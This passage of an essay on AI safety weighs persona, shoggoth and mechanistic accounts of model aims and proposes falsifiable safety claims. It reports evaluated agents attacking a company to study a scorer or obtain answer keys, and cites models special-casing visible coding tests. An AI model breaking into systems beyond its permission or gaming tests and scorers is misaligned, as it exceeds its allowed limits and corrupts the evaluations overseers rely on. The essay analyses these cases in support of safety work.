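The shoggoth, router and operating system accounts disagree about whether anything besides a simulated character steers the system towards particular outcomes. On the shoggoth account something else does, on the router account something else does to a limited extent, and on the operating system account nothing else does. At most one of these is true of a given model, so a pluralist can't treat them as compatible descriptions at different levels, as Marr's accounts of the cash register are. A pluralist can still say, on any of the three accounts, that the Assistant prefers harmless tasks. The conflict is over the added claim that knowing such preferences is enough, which plays the same role as the unstated "only" in disputes over what a model learned.

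Dennett's views still allow attributions of aims to be tested. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a discussion of Dennett, jbkjr (2021) argues that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent but, like Dennett, treats predictive success as objective. If one person attributes the system's aims to the Assistant and another attributes different aims to the network, they will expect different behaviour in some situations, and what the system does there can show that one of them is wrong.

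In reply to that essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that even if describing a system as a goal-seeker has worked in the past, that alone can't support a forecast about a new and dangerous situation. He said the forecast also needs other support, such as details of the mechanism, trends in the evidence or knowledge of what training tends to produce. jbkjr agreed, and added that a description should match the actual causes of behaviour as closely as possible to hold in new situations.

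The mechanist's best argument against the fifth inference is that the Assistant's character predicts the system's behaviour only while the Assistant stays in control, and whether it stays in control depends partly on the network. A pluralist can accept this argument and still hold that the character is real.

The Assistant's character may also vary. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that a model's dispositions in a particular conversation depend on a combination of several persona vectors. If so, a developer who had studied the Assistant in short, friendly exchanges might not know its character in a long and hostile one. Heavy reinforcement learning could also change the Assistant until it no longer resembled any character in the original text. A developer might then still be able to rely on knowing the Assistant, but not on reasoning about it as if it were a person. *I'm Bearish On Personas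 For ASI Safety* goes further, arguing that persona theory is already an incomplete account of how AI systems behave.

### Two motives for one attack

How developers describe an agent's aim also matters when they respond to an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation attacked the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked, not stealing answer keys. "The agents were trying to cheat" describes both motives, but the two motives lead to different predictions about what similar agents would do next.

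Suppose such agents obtain the correct answers by some other route. If they wanted only the answers, they should stop looking. If they wanted to understand the scorer, they should continue, because a correct answer might still fail if the scorer also checked how they had found it. Now suppose the developer moves the answer keys out of reach but leaves the scorer's code exposed. Agents that wanted only the answers would have little reason to break in, but agents that wanted to understand the scorer would still have one. Publishing the scoring rules would remove the reason to study the scorer but not the reason to look for the answers. A developer who acted on the wrong description could therefore secure the answer keys when the agents were after the scorer's code, or the reverse.

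### A rule for safety claims

Pluralists and mechanists could both accept a rule that every safety claim must state the description it uses, the range of conditions that description covers and the test result that would refute it. The description can be of a tactic, a character or a circuit, so the rule doesn't favour any level.

"The model no longer hacks" fails the rule. A better claim would be that the model special-cases in at most 1% of its answers on coding tasks with visible tests, under both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the training data. The developer could decide beforehand that seven or more hacks in 300 independent answers would refute the claim. If the true rate were 1%, that many would occur only about 3% of the time. The claim doesn't cover essays, so it isn't evidence about them.

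A mechanist could claim instead that a particular circuit produces the special-casing on those tasks, so silencing it should cut the rate to 1% or less. The claim would be false if the model kept special-casing at its old rate with the circuit silenced. The mechanist would also have to say whether the claim covers other languages and prompt formats, where the same marker may mean something different.

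The fifth inference needs the most rewriting. A developer could claim that the Assistant's preferences, measured in ordinary conversations, predict which option the system will choose in long tasks with little supervision. The developer would write down the predictions before the tasks began. The claim would fail if the system repeatedly worked towards an outcome that the measured preferences didn't favour.
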